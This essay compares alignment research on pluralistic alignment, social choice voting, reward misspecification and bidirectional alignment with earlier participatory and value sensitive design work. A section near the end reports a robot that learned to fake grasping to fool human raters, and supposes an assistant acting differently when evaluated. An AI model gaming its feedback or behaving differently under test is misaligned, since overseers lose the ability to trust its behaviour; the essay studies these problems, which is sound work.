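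A public panel's binding power can be limited to certain kinds of change. A laboratory could let the panel delay a release or add a safeguard, but require both the panel and safety specialists to agree before anyone removes a safeguard. The panel could still do harm by delaying an urgent repair, so repairs would need an exception. Because the laboratory would be tempted to label other releases as repairs, someone outside it would have to decide which releases qualified.

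## What was borrowed, what was found again and what was new

Alignment researchers now write about stakeholders, voting rules and public panels, which the participatory traditions studied earlier. But a later idea can resemble an earlier one without coming from it. The later idea can relate to the earlier one in four ways, each with its own test.

| Relation | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | The later researchers took the idea from the earlier work | They cite the earlier work and use it |
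| Rediscovered | The later researchers reached the same idea on their own | The idea is the same, and they don't cite the earlier work |
| Common ancestor | Both groups took the idea from a third source | Both cite that source, or the same people link the two groups |
| New | The earlier tradition didn't have the idea | Nobody can point to an earlier version |

None of these tests is conclusive, though a paper's reference list is better evidence of borrowing than its resemblance to earlier work. A researcher may pick up an idea in a seminar and forget where it came from, which would look like rediscovery. A claim that something is new would be disproved if someone found an earlier example.

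### Is alignment human-centered computing?

Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argues in about a page that alignment, or at least "the sensible kind", is a type of human-centered computing, the academic field that includes human-computer interaction. The argument has three premises:

1. Alignment research in universities and companies tries to make a complex technology do what people want.
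2. Human-centered computing has been doing this for over 40 years and has its own conferences, including CHI and FAccT.
3. The field has already studied the main questions, such as who the people are, how to learn what they want, whether their wishes are stable, and whether they can help with the design.

Gilbert concludes that alignment researchers should draw on this work instead of reinventing it under new names, and that perhaps nobody needs the word "alignment".

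The first premise is true of RLHF and much else. But Gilbert sets aside the worries about artificial general intelligence that made the term popular, and human-centered computing has least to offer on those problems. The second premise shows that the fields share a goal, but that doesn't make one part of the other, just as nursing and pharmacology are separate fields even though both aim to help patients recover.

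The third premise is the strongest. Gilbert's reference list would be a good start for an alignment researcher, since it includes Friedman's work on value sensitive design and bias as well as introductions to participatory design. But shared questions don't prove that anyone reinvented the answers, which would take historical cases to show.

### UrbanSim and pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment tries to serve many differing people or value systems instead of one averaged preference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

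- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add limits, for instance on safety.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
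- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to tell a new employer about an old psychiatric diagnosis, and 70% of the public would advise against it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the case for each choice. A steerable model gives the advice that fits the outlook she specifies. A distributional model advises against telling the employer in about seven of ten responses and in favor in the other three, which is useful for simulating a survey but strange as a way to advise a patient. Sorensen and colleagues accept that each type suits different uses and that one model may be unable to satisfy all three.

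UrbanSim's designers separated the values they built into their city simulation, such as fairness, from the stakeholder values that users were free to pursue. In pluralistic alignment, developers similarly set limits within which views can vary. UrbanSim let an environmental group and an association of estate agents present their cases side by side, much as an Overton-pluralistic answer would present them. Its separate indicators also resemble what Sorensen and colleagues call a multi-objective benchmark, which shows trade-offs by reporting a model's score on each goal instead of only a single total.

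Sorensen and colleagues cite neither UrbanSim nor any other work on value sensitive design or participatory design. They cite philosophers on pluralism, including Isaiah Berlin, John Rawls and Joseph Raz. This looks like rediscovery, even though ten of the 12 researchers worked at the University of Washington, where Friedman and colleagues had set up their laboratory in 1999.

Another part of the paper is borrowed. Its "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which model each person's judgement separately, build on the CHI paper *Jury Learning*, whose lead author, Mitchell Gordon, also co-wrote the roadmap. A formula then combines the jurors' scores:

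w = ((1/n) × Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where n is the number of jurors, j_i is juror i's score, and α sets how much the formula favours the worst-off. At α = 0 it gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score. At α = 1, where the formula itself breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place.

Suppose three clinicians give 9 to a summary that includes old diagnoses and two patients give it 2, while all five give 6 to a summary that includes those diagnoses only with permission. The first summary scores higher than the second at α = 0 (6.2 to 6) but lower at α = 1 (4.9 to 6), so whoever sets α decides whether the clinicians or the patients get the summary they prefer.

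UrbanSim had nothing like distributional pluralism, which builds on research that compares models' answers with opinion polls. Sorensen and colleagues used it to test whether alignment training makes models less representative. They measured the distance between the distribution of models' answers and that of people's answers in Japan, the United States and Germany, with 0 meaning the two were identical. Training increased the distance in all of these comparisons. For Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. On a personality questionnaire, however, training moved GPT-3's answers closer to people's. The models are now old. Some had been trained only to follow instructions, without human feedback, so the results don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

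Later researchers have turned these definitions into training methods and tests. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to offer several perspectives, whereas an earlier method needed a separate model for each community. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, the models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed a policy. A hospital that checked only its assistant's answers could therefore miss that the assistant was applying another organisation's values.

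### Votes among stakeholder models

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that alignment researchers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' judgements. They suggest two ways to add an explicit vote to a method like RLHF.

In one approach, several people rank the possible answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In the other, a model learns to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate an answer. When a user sends a prompt, the system writes many candidate answers, simulates how a representative group would rate them, and returns the winner.

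The second proposal is close to WeBuildAI, in which models of 23 people voted on food donations. Conitzer and colleagues don't cite WeBuildAI, but calling their proposal a rediscovery would be misleading, because both lines of work draw on social choice theory and involve some of the same people. Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia worked on both WeBuildAI and the earlier voting system for self-driving cars, which Conitzer and colleagues cite, though only as an example of a platform built to collect people's judgements. Procaccia had also edited a handbook of computational social choice with Conitzer. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* is a simpler case of borrowing, since it cites WeBuildAI for the Borda vote it proposes.

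Alignment researchers also learned from social choice theory about faults they might otherwise have missed. One is that the winner can change when someone adds a clone, an option so similar to an existing one that voters rank the two next to each other. Suppose the hospital panel votes only on whether to include old diagnoses always (A) or with permission (B). The three clinicians outvote the two patients, and A wins. If someone adds a slight rewording of B that everyone ranks just below the original, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. This could matter in practice because chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, and ordinary RLHF implicitly follows something close to the Borda rule.

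Averaging also lets raters shift the result by exaggerating. If three raters honestly give an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, but the first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median would prevent this, because it stays at 6 either way.

Conitzer and colleagues also say that feedback should ideally reflect everyone the system will affect, with representatives for those who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children. They don't cite value sensitive design, which had made nearly the same recommendation in 2006. This part does pass the test for rediscovery, although "stakeholder" was such a common word by 2024 that people could think of the idea without Friedman's work.

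By June 2026 there was enough research for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which treats alignment as partly a matter of finding fair principles for including people's different values. A better voting rule can make the training fairer to the hospital's patients, but it doesn't give them a way to appeal.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known studies of algorithmic bias, examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting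 this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Alignment researchers call a similar mistake reward misspecification, in which a developer rewards something measurable that differs from what she wants. The dates show that they were not just renaming a problem fairness researchers had found. Shen and colleagues trace the worry to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made reward hacking part of a research agenda in 2016, three years before the health study.

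The fairness side also has earlier roots. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 account of technical bias included attempts to turn human judgements into numbers, and disputes about fair employment tests go back to the 1960s. Both lines of work may owe something to older ideas in economics and social science, such as Goodhart's law from 1975, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. A common source is therefore plausible, but a widely known idea is weaker evidence of one than a shared citation. By 2024 the connection was explicit, at least on the alignment side. When Shen and colleagues discussed how AI systems exploit badly specified goals, they listed algorithmic bias among the problems society already faces.

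The two problems also differ. The health algorithm predicted costs, as its designers intended, without exploiting a loophole, and researchers found the fault by comparing its scores with how ill patients were. A system that learns to maximise a reward, by contrast, may find a new loophole after the developer closes the old one. The health study also showed whom the error harmed, which is easy to leave out when describing the same mistake only as a gap between a reward and a goal.

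### Co-design and bidirectional alignment

Shen and colleagues use the term "bidirectional alignment" for a process that adapts AI to people and helps people adapt to AI. People adapt partly by learning to understand, criticise and work with AI systems. They argue that the process has to continue after a system's release, because using AI changes what people want from it.

Participatory designers had worked from a related observation. In the UTOPIA project, for example, newspaper workers discovered what they wanted by trying out mock-ups. Shen and colleagues' 2024 review cites Gilbert's paper and *Jury Learning* but nothing led by Friedman. The influence of the earlier design work became clearer in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a CHI workshop that names value sensitive design and participatory design among its themes. The workshop's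 organisers include staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The organisers of a 2025 workshop at a machine learning conference wrote that researchers in human-computer interaction had been "notably absent" from earlier alignment workshops. Their workshop received more than 100 submissions. This is mostly a case of borrowing, by people who brought their own field's methods.

The 2024 review sorts human values using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, chosen partly because its categories are meant to apply across cultures. Researchers in value sensitive design had already argued for years about whether to start from a universal list, but the review didn't take up that argument. The list helped it find that none of the papers it covered had studied loyalty or protecting the environment, but such a list is less likely to reveal a local concern, such as some Korean Christians' worry that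 AI makes prayer less authentic.

Bidirectional alignment also differs from co-design in who has to change. A nurse who learns to check the assistant's summaries for missing allergies has adapted to the AI, but she might have preferred the hospital to fix the assistant. The Norwegian metalworkers organised because they didn't want employers to fit workers to machines. Shen and colleagues do want people to be able to criticise AI and shape its behaviour, but a nurse who has no power to change or refuse the assistant may only be able to adapt.

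### What the participatory traditions lacked

Gilbert's complaint about reinvention fits pluralistic alignment best and reward misspecification worst. It doesn't apply at all to several problems that alignment researchers studied but the participatory traditions hardly addressed.

A system can learn to game the feedback people give it. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. They wanted one robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object to the people judging the clips.

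The case involved a simple simulated robot, so it doesn't show how often commercial models behave this way. But consultation can't solve the problem it reveals. Even if a patients' council wrote excellent rules for the hospital's assistant, training could still produce a model that pursues whatever the grader rewards.

An AI system may also behave differently when people are testing it. Participatory design depends on prototypes, which are useful only if the finished system behaves the same way. The browser that Friedman's team redesigned handled cookies the same way whether or not researchers were watching. If an AI assistant wrote discreet summaries for the patients' council and revealing ones afterwards, the council's approval would mean very little.

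Finally, scalable oversight is the problem of overseeing a system whose work people may be unable to check. The UTOPIA printers were better at page layout than the computer, so they could check its work. But a doctor who asks an AI model to find a pattern in 10,000 records can't read them all to check the result, and the patients are even less able to.

Participatory researchers knew that systems can surprise their designers. Friedman and Nissenbaum had described emergent bias, and complaints from affected people can reveal failures that a laboratory missed. But the participatory traditions lacked an account of a system whose training rewards it for looking better than it is. Alignment research added that account, and any community that wants real control over an advanced AI system will need it.

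### Papers that don't define "value"

Alignment researchers have been less careful about what they are aligning systems to. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% didn't specify which group's values they meant.

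The substitution matters because a preference between two answers can hide the reason for it. A patient might choose the shorter summary because it leaves out her diagnosis, or because she's tired. A reward model gets the same data either way. If it learns to favor short summaries, a model trained with it may produce a very short one that consists mainly of the diagnosis.

The percentages in Smart and colleagues' review need some caution. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four influential ones, all about training models on human preferences or closely related methods, so it's unsurprising that most of the papers they found used preferences too. The sample also stops in 2024 and misses most of the work that followed Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap.

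The readers also disagreed about what counts as a definition. Pairs of readers gave the same answer to that question 75% of the time, but they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance if each had said "no" to a random 79% of papers. Smart and colleagues put average agreement across all their questions at around 85%, but the 15 figures they report average about 70%. They acknowledge that the questions were hard to reduce to fixed answers.

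The criticism holds despite these problems, though the exact figure of 79% may not. Smart and colleagues kept only papers that treated values as a central subject rather than using the word in passing. Dönmez and Falenska's separate review reached a similar conclusion.

Not every paper needs a theory of value. An engineer who makes reward models train faster can leave the subject to others. Some researchers have also been candid about the limits of their work. Smart and colleagues quote an OpenAI paper that says its method aligned GPT-3 mostly with the preferences of the company's labellers and researchers, not with human values in general. The lack of a theory becomes serious when a company tells a hospital that its model is aligned with human values but can't say which values or whose.

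Value sensitive design defined "value", but so broadly that the term includes everyday things such as morning tea. A definition would help alignment researchers most if it required them to name the people they had asked and to check whether the trained model does what those people wanted.
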